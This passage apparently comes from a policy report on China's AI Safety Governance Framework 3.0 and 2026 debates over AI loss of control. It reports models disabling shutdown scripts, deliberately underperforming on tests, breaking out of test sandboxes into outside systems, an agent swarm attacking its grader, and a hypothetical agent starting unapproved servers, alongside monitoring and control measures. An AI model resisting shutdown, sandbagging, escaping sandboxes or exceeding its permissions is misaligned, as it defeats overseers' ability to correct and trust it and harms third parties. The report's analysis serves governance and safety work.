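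In the section on agents, TC260 gives a different cause of unauthorised access. It warns in item 2.2.1(a) that poor management of identities and permissions can lead to stolen credentials, impersonation or excessive authorisation, so that an agent uses tools or reaches resources it should not have. The earlier example would belong here if the company had given the agent the colleague's key by mistake, but under 2.1.1(d) if the agent went looking for the key. The logs of the rented machines could look the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to reconstruct how the agent got the key.

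Neither item grades what a system takes by how serious it is. Hu Naying does so in the article for Xinhua, noting that obtaining public material about a test does much less harm than breaking into a company's working systems. A developer that counted both as "behaviour deviating from expectations" would learn how often its models overstep, but not how dangerous they are.

### The cases in the first box

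Below item 2.1.1(d), TC260 placed a box on the risk of "unexpected autonomous behaviour". In it, the committee describes three kinds of case, citing reports from the industry:

- A few models received a user's instruction to shut down a service and refused. They changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- A few models noticed that they were in a test. They then deliberately performed worse and disguised what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
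- Models that wanted higher test scores used weaknesses or configuration errors in the test environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real systems outside.

The box names no company, model or source. The last case almost certainly refers to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI confirmed in late July, so the drafters must have added it less than two months before publication. The shutdown case resembles experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script that was about to switch it off while it was solving maths problems.

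A model could get a favourable result by deliberately doing badly on a test that measures a dangerous ability. A developer might restrict a model that scores highly on hacking, for example, so a low score could help the model avoid restrictions. TC260 does not explain this, and the behaviour is slightly at odds with that of the models that broke out of a test to raise their scores.

The committee says such conduct matters because, as models become more autonomous, safety constraints may fail, and models may evade human intervention and abuse system permissions. It says this creates new challenges for keeping AI controllable and interruptible, and for the validity of safety tests.

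*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing, so it started from the general meaning of control. Control requires a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct the process. In the cases in the box, a model that performs worse in tests makes the assessment less accurate, and a model that disables its shutdown script prevents correction, though each case is small in scale.

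Tsinghua CISS also separates two meanings of *shikong*. A thing can stop working according to rules or to what people want, or people can lose their ability to steer and manage it. A lift that stops at the wrong floor is out of control in the first sense, but not in the second if an engineer can still cut its power. TC260 uses the first sense in its item on groups of robots, where one machine out of control can set off a chain of accidents.

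Most of the box concerns behaviour that breaks the rules. The shutdown case comes closest to people losing control, because the model stopped an order to shut down from taking effect. But TC260 does not report that anyone was unable to stop such a model by other means, such as closing the program or switching off the machine.

### Power-seeking without the word "power"

In item 2.1.1(d) and the first box, TC260 writes about system permissions and does not use the phrase "seeking power". The Chinese word for permissions, *quanxian* (权限), shares its first character with *quanli* (权力), the ordinary word for power. Permissions and power overlap in practice, since an agent with administrator's rights can lock out the human administrators. But permissions are much narrower than the "external power" of the earlier scenarios, which could also mean money or political influence.

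TC260 does describe models deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities, refusing instructions and resisting shutdown, all of which a power-seeking system would probably do. The item presents this conduct as possible, and the box reports cases of most of it. TC260 attributes every case to a model trying to continue a task or get a better result. It does not suggest that any model sought influence over people for its own sake or for use beyond the task.

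That is consistent with instrumental convergence, which does not require a model to value power for its own sake. It is equally consistent with training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks but did not teach it that an order to stop comes first. Hu also mentions this cause, writing that a model may exploit gaps in the rules if training and evaluation put too much weight on completion rates.

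Trying the shutdown again after the task is finished would be one way to tell the explanations apart. If a model resists only because shutdown would interrupt its task, it should then stop resisting. If it still resisted, the task could no longer explain its behaviour, and power-seeking or self-preservation would become more likely. The cases in the box all happened during a task or a test, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

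Self-awareness, which appeared alongside power in the earlier scenarios, is also absent from the item and the box. TC260 instead describes models that discover they are being tested, a simpler property that researchers can measure. A model might recognise a test from an unrealistic company name or a suspiciously neat folder of files, without being conscious. This description lets the committee avoid the question of consciousness while still covering the part of self-awareness that matters most for testing.

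### Attacks that nobody ordered

Framework 3.0 describes a related danger in its section on application risks, under the effects of AI on cybersecurity. The first two items there cover people who use AI to attack and defences that can't keep up. Item 2.2.3(c) describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate goal, oversteps the rules, spontaneously forms an intention to attack, and carries out the attack on its own. In severe cases, this may cause a large-scale security incident without warning.

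These items differ in who intends the attack. With a human attacker, investigators can look for a motive, a group or a government. But an agent that breaks into a server to get a file it needs for its work may belong to a respectable company that doesn't know about the break-in. Shao told Cao that this could make incidents between countries dangerous, because a victim would struggle to tell a technical accident from deliberate sabotage.

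The phrase "forms an intention" is stronger than it needs to be. Hu cautions in the same article for Xinhua that behaviour resembling deception does not prove that a model has subjective intentions like a person's, although the harm can still be real. The same applies to attacks. TC260 could make its point without the word "intention" by saying that the plan to attack came from the agent's own reasoning and that nobody had asked for it.

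In the second box, TC260 explains how a flaw in reasoning becomes an attack. Models have become much better at coding and at planning over many steps, and owners give agents network access and let them run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the sandbox isolation and the monitoring are not good enough, "abnormal reasoning" can turn directly into real operations. While a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, an agent with the right permissions acts on the same reasoning before anyone has read it.

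The committee adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. This mixes evidence of the models' abilities (the simulated attacks) with evidence of their tendencies (the escapes, which broke test rules).

The scale of such an attack helps explain the worry about incidents without warning. China's Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence, described the Hugging Face break-in in a public notice on 5 August 2026, *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒*. The ministry said the model performed tens of thousands of automated operations with no human instruction during the process. No security team could review that many steps one at a time during the attack.

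The first and second boxes cover overlapping events. A model that escapes from a test and enters another company's servers is an example in both, as a defect of the model in one and a danger of its use in the other. The arrangement is reasonable, but a reader who counts entries could think TC260 has found two separate dangers.

### Self-replication and the conditions for it

Self-replication is missing from the preface, the principles, the section on inherent risks and item 2.2.3(c), although it is the best measured of the four behaviours and researchers in Shanghai did much of the measuring. Framework 2.0 put it in the scenario under derivative risks, so its absence from a list of present defects does not show that TC260 dropped it.

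If the drafters wanted reported cases of misconduct, they had good reason to keep self-replication out of that list. The committee's boxes are about models that broke a rule or disobeyed an order. In most of the self-replication experiments, people had told the models to copy themselves, and the models that launched extra copies unprompted had permission to manage the service.

The inherent risks do include several conditions that would make replication easier or harder to undo. TC260 warns that defects in chips, scheduling platforms and computing networks could let someone steal a model's weights, which would remove a major obstacle to replicating models that companies keep on their own servers. It also warns that security problems can cross from one part of a computing network to another, which a copy spreading between machines would exploit.

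TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy at once. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault could publish a corrected version but could not force anyone to install it. TC260 discusses the difficulty of updating copies that people download, but the same difficulty would apply equally to copies that a model made of itself.

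In the same item, TC260 also criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models as opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. It lists the weaknesses of both kinds of model, even though Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight ones. The weaknesses of open models are more relevant to self-replication.

Item 2.2.3(a) comes closest in these passages to describing a self-spreading AI. TC260 writes that attackers could even build autonomous cyberweapons and spread them. Palisade's chain of break-ins across four countries showed what such a weapon might look like. But the committee is describing human attackers, so this belongs with misuse. The item does not address whether an AI that someone released deliberately would remain under that person's control.

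### Has the scenario become a technical fault?

Together, these passages suggest that TC260 now treats part of its loss-of-control scenario as a current technical fault, where it previously saw a distant possibility. The committee words some passages with more certainty than others, which gives some idea of how far its view has changed.

| Passage in Framework 3.0 | Subject | How certain the wording is |
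|---|---|---|
| Preface | Recursive self-improvement | AI has "already" shown the tendency; whether it will escape control is open |
| Introduction to part two | AI escaping human control | "May even" occur |
| 2.1.1(a) | False output | Exists |
| 2.1.1(d) | Taking permissions and resources, deceiving evaluators | "May" occur |
| First box | Refused shutdown, underperformance, break-ins | Has occurred, according to industry reports |
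| 2.2.3(c) | Attacks that agents start themselves | Stated plainly; only a large-scale incident "may" follow |
| Second box | Breaking out of tests | Has occurred "many times" in research and tests |

TC260 listed one form of unauthorised resource acquisition among the defects of models, three entries below false output, when it could have left every form in the scenario about the future. That placement is good evidence for this reading. The motive supports it too, because a model needs neither self-awareness nor a sudden leap in intelligence to take something that helps it finish a task. People can therefore look for the problem without waiting for a new kind of AI. Engineers can also work now on the committee's stated concerns, interruptibility and valid tests.

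This reading fits what people around the framework said. Wang Lihong cited agents escaping from tests as evidence of an emerging extreme risk. In the CCTV News interview, Wen Yuheng described a structural change in governance. Wen argued that people used to project the physical world into networks, but agents' actions in networks now affect the physical world. Wen thinks these risks have already reached the real world.

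The word "may" in item 2.1.1(d) is weaker evidence against the reading than it looks, because TC260 also uses it for many known problems, such as leaks of personal data. Still, TC260 writes that false output exists but that unauthorised acquisition may occur, and the box below attributes its cases to reports by others. The drafters seem sure that the behaviour is possible but less sure how common it is. For shutdown refusal and underperformance, they also limit the claim to "a few" (*gebie*, 个别) models.

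Framework 3.0 still lists an escape from human control among the derivative risks, and still describes it as something that could happen. The opening of part one calls for research into shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks", which implies that such guidelines do not yet exist. The first principle includes threats to human survival among the dangers that call for timely measures. Framework 3.0 therefore adds a present-day version of some of these behaviours but keeps the extreme outcome as a separate possibility.

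"Fault" is also a slightly misleading word if it suggests a bug that someone can find and fix. Ordinary mistakes are partly to blame in these cases. TC260 mentions configuration errors in the test environment, and Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London whom Cao quotes, argued that the real problem in OpenAI's case was its failure to control its own test. A better sandbox would solve that problem, but it would not change a model's tendency to look for ways around whatever blocks its goal, and a model that plans better will find more of these ways.

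Other Chinese officials and experts have also resisted treating the incidents as mere faults. The Ministry of State Security wrote that the Hugging Face break-in was by no means an isolated technical accident. But the ministry also used the break-in to warn people about foreign AI tools, so it had reasons to stress the danger. Shao took a calmer view. He saw the issue as AI's ability to act independently crossing a new threshold while safety measures lagged behind, rather than AI suddenly going out of control. The framework reads in a similar way, with the defect lying partly in the model and partly in the gap between the model and its safeguards.

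The publicity for Framework 3.0 gives little sign that TC260 wanted to announce a change of mind. The official release notice mentions updated risk categories but none of the four behaviours. The CCTV News summary, which includes experts from two of the drafting bodies, focuses on grading risks and matching measures to them, and does not mention loss of control. Short notices leave out a lot, so these omissions prove little about the text, but they suggest that the drafters expected most readers to care more about compliance than about AI escaping human control.

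The reading therefore holds directly for only one of the four behaviours, resource acquisition, and only where a model takes what it needs for its current task. It holds only indirectly for power-seeking, through conduct such as deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown. The passages on present defects do not support it for self-replication. Self-improvement fits neither half of the description, because TC260 regards it as already visible but does not list it as a defect, and the companies producing it are doing so on purpose.

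## What Framework 3.0 asks developers and regulators to do

TC260 gives its broadest instructions in principle 1.5, where it asks for better prevention of "prominent risks" such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It also asks for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. It uses the phrase *tuidong goujian* (推动构建), "promote the building of", so it is describing a system that China has yet to finish.

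Some early warning already exists. In 2026, Chinese agencies issued alerts about OpenClaw, the agent program that Wang Lihong later used as an example. AI Safety in China reports that a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology flagged risky versions on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. Anyone could download and examine OpenClaw, but when an unreleased model breaks out of a test, its developer may be the only one who knows. An early-warning system would then depend on the developer's willingness to report it.

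TC260 published practice guidelines for emergency response on 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0. They explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

The committee has called for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks before. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which appeared ten months before Framework 3.0, already credited TC260 with calling for "consensus-based guidelines". The paper sets the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, which it says is consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disasters. One route to catastrophe it describes is an AI that evades its creators' control and acquires resources to replicate itself and amass power. TC260's own sentence on catastrophic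 risks includes no figure or scenario, so it does little to help regulators decide when such guidelines should apply.

### Countermeasures and developer guidelines

The technical countermeasures take up about six pages of the Chinese text. Roughly two cover inherent risks, three cover application risks and one covers derivative risks, the class that includes AI escaping human control. But page counts are a crude measure, and much of the work of preventing an escape belongs under inherent risks, where TC260 lists models that take permissions, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions.

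The committee's two boxes on misbehaving models imply some remedies, including better sandboxes, reliable ways to interrupt a model and valid safety tests. A developer could make interruption more reliable by keeping the shutdown script on a machine the agent cannot access, so that the agent cannot edit it. Valid tests are harder to achieve because a test has to look enough like ordinary work that the model does not recognise it, and models will probably get better at recognising tests as they become more capable.

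Framework 2.0, from 2025, named specific emergency tools, such as circuit breakers and a one-click stop. TC260 says it adjusted its technical measures for the 2026 version, so the earlier list is a guide to the committee's thinking but may differ from its current advice.

The guidelines in part five are organized by stage of a system's life cycle, from development to use. According to SESEC, TC260 adopted this structure in Framework 2.0, replacing guidelines organized by stakeholder. The section for model developers is about two pages long.

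According to state television's summary of Framework 3.0, companies should build safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and "exit", meaning the withdrawal of a product (CCTV News). They should also have emergency procedures for discovering, locating and dealing with problems. The exit stage matters for loss of control. In one of the Fudan scenarios, a system copied itself to another server after reading that a new version would replace it. A developer who tests a model only before launch would not see how it behaves when someone retires it.

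Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the same programme that testers should keep changing the content, scope and setting of their tests as the technology develops. This is sensible for any product that changes quickly. It also helps with models that behave differently under test, because a fixed test becomes easier to recognise once descriptions of it enter the training data.

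TC260 also addresses people who download models. The presenter who interviewed Wen Yuheng said that Framework 3.0 strengthens the rules on open-source safety and sets red lines for downloading and using open models (CCTV News). Giving downloaders duties makes sense because the original developer cannot repair or recall every copy. But these duties will not restrain people who don't intend to obey them, such as someone who wants to build a self-spreading cyberweapon.

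### How TC260 grades a risk

Principle 1.2 calls for grading risks by application setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matching measures to the grade. Framework 2.0 had five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Wen calls this approach a "dynamic balance", in which safety requirements rise when innovation reveals higher risks and fall when the risks are lower.

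Each dimension is easy to understand. An agent that controls a chemical plant can do more harm than one that sorts photos. An agent that plans and acts over many steps can cause problems that a simple program cannot, and a fault in a product with 100 million users affects more people than the same fault in an office tool. How to combine the dimensions is less obvious. An extremely capable model with ten users could deserve a high or low grade, depending on how much weight each dimension gets.

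Principle 1.2 does not tie any grade to self-replication, self-improvement or any other dangerous ability. Of the dimensions it lists, "level of intelligence" comes closest, but a general measure of intelligence can miss these abilities. Two models might score the same on reasoning tests while only one can break into a server and install a copy of itself there. The list ends with *deng* (等), "and so on", so Appendix 1 or a later standard could add specific abilities.

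Setting and scale have another weakness as measures of loss of control, because both describe a system already in use. A model still in the laboratory has no customers or real application, so it would score low on both, however capable it was. Yet the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. If graders relied mainly on setting and scale, they could give such a model its lowest grade while its developer was disabling safeguards to find out what it could do. Western capability thresholds avoid this problem because they apply to the model itself.

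Like the grading scheme, TC260's work on standards focuses on applications. The national standard it invited experts to help draft in 2025 is for classifying and grading AI applications. Application grading is also first on the committee's list of 2026 priorities, published on 4 April, shortly after it set up the working group that Zhou Bowen leads. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou had said it should anticipate frontier risks, meaning those of the most advanced models. The list includes agent safety and safety guardrails, but nothing on grading models by their dangerous capabilities.

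### Managing agents

TC260 devotes its longest appendix to managing the risks of agents. The main text sorts those risks into four groups, and each suggests a different kind of control. The table pairs each group with controls from an industry guide to assistant agents, which Xinhua's website and CAICT published with other organisations on 10 June 2026. The guide is not part of Framework 3.0, but it shows what Chinese specialists consider practical.

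| Risk in Framework 3.0 | What can go wrong | Control in the June guide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals the agent's credentials, or its owner grants it too much access | "Least privilege", meaning only the access that the task requires |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands the request, drifts from the task, or an attacker changes its goal | Human review of high-risk operations |
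| Use of tools | A tool returns false data, or an attacker takes it over | A gateway that checks each request to use a tool |
| Memory | False or stolen records lead to bad decisions or leaks | Separate sessions, encrypted storage and protection against tampering |

The guide also calls for sandbox isolation while an agent is acting, and for monitoring group behaviour when several agents work together. Its five levels, L1 to L5, rise with how well an assistant protects itself and its users, whereas TC260's grades rise with danger. A buyer who confused the two scales could choose the wrong product. Xinhua's report on the guide also recommends building the agency's news archive into assistants as a trusted source of knowledge, so the publisher has a commercial interest in at least some of the advice.

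A month earlier, in May 2026, the CAC and other government bodies issued guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, these told developers to improve their ability to discover improper behaviour by an agent, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. The guidelines listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Its inclusion with these risks suggests a fairly ordinary meaning, an agent that misbehaves at work, and the four abilities fit that meaning. The newspaper writes that the guidelines "require" these improvements but mentions no penalty for developers that fail to make them.

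Under the same guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, which extends an idea from Framework 2.0's appendix on trustworthy AI. This approach can work well when decisions are few and clear, such as whether to send a payment. But a programming agent may make hundreds of small decisions in an hour. If it asks about all of them, the user will soon approve requests without reading them, which is passive loss of control on a small scale. If it asks only about important ones, then the agent, or the company that configured it, decides what counts as important.

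Giving users the final say over an agent's actions also protects them better than it protects outsiders, who cannot veto actions that would harm them. Hugging Face, for example, had no veto when OpenAI's models entered its servers. A user who wants quick results may even welcome a shortcut that harms someone else. Limits on what the agent can access protect outsiders more reliably because they do not depend on the user's attention or good intentions.

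### A coding agent that starts extra servers

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent credentials for its cloud account so it can test new code on one server. The tests are slow, so during the night the agent starts 12 more servers to run them in parallel, which the credentials allow but nobody has approved. It finishes before the staff arrive.

Under Framework 3.0, the shop has an application risk because it granted the agent more access than the job required. If the shop's instructions limited the agent to one server, the incident is also a case of a model breaking rules to finish a task. The shop could solve the access problem that night by narrowing the agent's credentials, but only further training by the model's developer could reduce the model's tendency to ignore limits in its instructions.

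The case looks minor on the three dimensions. The setting is software testing at a shop, and the scale is one company. Only the level of intelligence raises the grade, since the agent plans and acts on its own. A grader would probably choose low or moderate on the five-level scale of Framework 2.0. The same behaviour could count as major at a company that runs a power grid. But if the 12 servers were running copies of the agent instead of tests, the grade would be the same, even though the copies would matter far more for loss of control.

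Several controls could have prevented the episode. Credentials limited to one server would have made it impossible to create extra servers, and a tool gateway could have rejected the request. A rule requiring a person to approve new servers would have delayed the tests until morning, a real drawback that would lead some companies to leave the rule out.

Once the servers are running, the four abilities in the May guidelines give a reasonable order of work:

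1. *Discover*: an alert goes off because the account has 13 servers instead of one.
2. *Intervene*: an employee pauses the agent.
3. *Block*: the shop cancels the credentials, along with any new ones the agent has created.
4. *Recover*: staff save the logs, shut down the extra servers and look for anything the agent left behind, such as scheduled jobs or copies of itself.

The order matters because if staff deleted the servers while the agent was still working and held valid credentials, it might start new ones to finish its tests. Recovery would be harder with an open-weight model because each server could hold everything a copy needs to run, so staff would have to find them all.

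Principle 1.3 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users, but doesn't say who should act first. In this case the shop must act first because it controls the account. It should then tell the developer, who may be hearing of similar cases from other customers. The cloud company could also help by asking for confirmation when an account suddenly grows from one server to 13. China's AI Industry Alliance already treats cloud providers as the main way to influence OpenClaw and has run security tests with them in mind. Thirteen Chinese companies signed its commitments on agent safety in early February.

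The shop's reporting duties are less clear. It could use TC260's 2025 practice guidelines to classify and grade the event for its own records. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents to the authorities, whatever the cause, but 12 surplus servers in the shop's own account may not count as an incident. The shop would most likely pay a larger bill and write an internal note. Useful evidence would then be lost, because harmless cases show how often agents overstep. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies like the alliance can pass on incidents and notices to AI users and security companies. That would be one way to collect these cases.

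If the agent had instead broken into another company's account to get the servers, the victim could go to the police. The Ministry of Public Security handles cybercrime, and investigators would have to decide whether the shop, the developer or neither had committed an offence.

### Who checks, and what a company risks by ignoring the text

Companies, outside parties and regulators all help check compliance, but outside assessment is partly optional. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission one, unless another rule requires it.

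CAICT is one of the more prominent outside testers. In its first results for 2026, agents that run on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark in February, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's subjects, and AI Safety in China could not tell when the rest would follow. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so researchers can see a trend but customers cannot tell which products to avoid.

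A company that ignores Framework 3.0 breaks no law by doing so. The penalties come from other rules, and The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* shows how unevenly those rules cover loss of control:

- *Generative AI services.* The measures of 2023 apply to services for the public. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must file with the authorities and, where applicable, pass a security assessment before launch. Research and development that the public cannot use is exempt, so a model that breaks out of an internal test could fall outside these measures.
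- *Ethics review.* Since March 2026, organisations have had to put most AI activities before an internal ethics committee. Highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may need review by outside experts as well. This is the binding rule closest to loss of control, though it would probably not send the shop's coding agent to outside experts.
- *The Cybersecurity Law.* Article 20, which lawmakers added in 2025, tells the state to strengthen AI ethics, risk prevention and supervision. AI Safety in China and The Legal 500 agree that it creates no detailed duties for developers.

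The CAC has begun to enforce its AI rules more actively, but mostly on subjects other than loss of control. Its nationwide campaign of April 2026 targeted companies that had skipped compulsory filing, mishandled training data, left AI-generated content unlabelled or spread false information. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. Although people can spot violations such as unlabelled videos, they would have no way of noticing that a model had copied itself during an internal test.

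Standards could close part of this gap. According to the Legal 500, mandatory national standards are legally binding in specified areas, and regulators often refer to recommended standards when assessing a company's legal compliance. A recommended standard on agents could therefore have practical force without a new statute. TC260 was already drafting a national standard on agent security in the spring of 2026, and AI Safety in China predicted that the OpenClaw episode would speed up the work.

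A general AI law would go further, but the national legislature has published no draft, although it included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law with a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. The outline of its newest version would require developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic crises that a technical loss of control might trigger, and would extend the same duties to agents.

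## Anthropic's warnings of 2026 and Beijing's response

People at Anthropic issued several warnings about losing control of AI between June and September 2026, the last of them two days before TC260 released Framework 3.0. The company published an essay in June. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of recklessness, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, responded with a personal estimate of the risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei then proposed that the whole industry slow down. The company's position is easily confused with its employees' personal views. The writer Cal Newport, for example, headlined a response to the employees' posts as though the company itself had threatened to kill billions of people.

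### The June essay on AI that builds itself

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They write that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people and may never be able to, but that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

In Favaro and Clark's account, people lose control by delegating. Engineers first hand over writing code, then running experiments, and finally choosing what to study. After that, the pace of research depends on available computing power, and people mostly check results. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could then compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Favaro and Clark also describe a good outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or stop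 development if they can't. They are less certain about how alignment will turn out than about almost anything else in the essay.

Self-improvement is the only one of the four behaviours that this scenario needs, because the company itself supplies the machines.

Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

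Another experiment came closer to open-ended research. Agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic measured how much of a known performance gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

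The evidence is weakest on judgement, which matters most for the argument. Anthropic asked various models what they would do next at 129 points where its researchers had taken a detour. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So models can often improve on a poor decision, but they would need to do far more than this to run a research programme.

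Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the essay a "bait and switch", according to Futurism. He argued that Anthropic had raised the fear of losing control but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". His summary of the evidence is fair, and Favaro and Clark themselves say that people still set the direction. But they argue that most progress in AI comes from the incremental work Claude now does well, so research could speed up greatly even if models never learn to choose good problems. They also concede that the slowest step limits the whole process and that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

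Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it did not offer to stop on its own. A joint pause would be hard to arrange because developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on each other, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Favaro and Clark thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who was in the lead.

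In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The think tank IFP later reported more than 1,300.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

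Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. In the post, which the Turkish news site Harici printed, he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives play down the danger in public but admit their fear in private.

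His main argument is that competition is driving both companies towards self-improving systems that nobody knows how to control. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon added that models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely recognised tests. He also cited the recent hacking incidents at AI companies. Those incidents involved resource acquisition, and recognising tests could help a power-seeking model hide, but the danger he names is self-improvement. Most of this evidence was already public, but he added an insider's account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

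Hubinger confirmed part of that account the next day. He wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

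The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal estimate. His post contains no calculation and describes no route to extinction, so the estimate cannot be tied to any of the four behaviours. It seems to be about future systems, since the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considers current models low-risk. His admission that there is no plan is more useful than the number, because he leads the team that would be expected to produce a plan.

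Coxon's main post drew more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about the danger.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up.

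The first is self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. Left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

The other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating it. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate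 slowdown in AI development*, shortened the range to "as little as six months".

This scenario involves more of the four behaviours than the June essay describes. Hijacking computers is resource acquisition. A lasting botnet would presumably also have to copy software from machine to machine, although Amodei does not mention self-replication. The attack on the grader could be a small sign of power-seeking because it targeted the agents' own overseer, but it may only have been a way to get a better score.

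Amodei's forecast is much less certain than his account of the incident. It depends on capabilities continuing to improve quickly while alignment does not, and on defenders failing to keep up. Taking over the internet would be far harder than breaking into one company, because many organisations would be repairing and disconnecting machines at the same time. Even Palisade's self-copying agents had succeeded only against deliberately weak servers. The forecast does have a date, so people can judge it between March and September 2027.

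Amodei proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside testers, such as METR, get ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors cannot always coordinate legally.
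3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing would not mean halting training. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models show what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that progress should be slower, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

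### Motive and exaggeration

Critics had been questioning Anthropic's motives since June. Futurism pointed out that a pause would lock in the lead of a company that had just become the world's most valuable AI developer, at $1 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the essay was more "marketing hype". In China, a commentary from Fudan University noted that the call for a pause came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public. The commentary also wrongly says that skilled researchers typically need four to eight hours for a 52-fold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's essay gives that time for a fourfold speed-up.

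The employees' letter drew similar suspicion. The AI Daily Brief listed complaints of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Some critics also asked why the companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

Marketing alone does not convincingly explain the warnings. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and competitors expressed the same fears. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, describes "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, which is a clear example of resource acquisition.

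However, agreement among competitors does not rule out regulatory capture, because they might all benefit from the same rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification. Embedded evaluators would partly address this concern by letting outsiders see whether a company follows its own advice.

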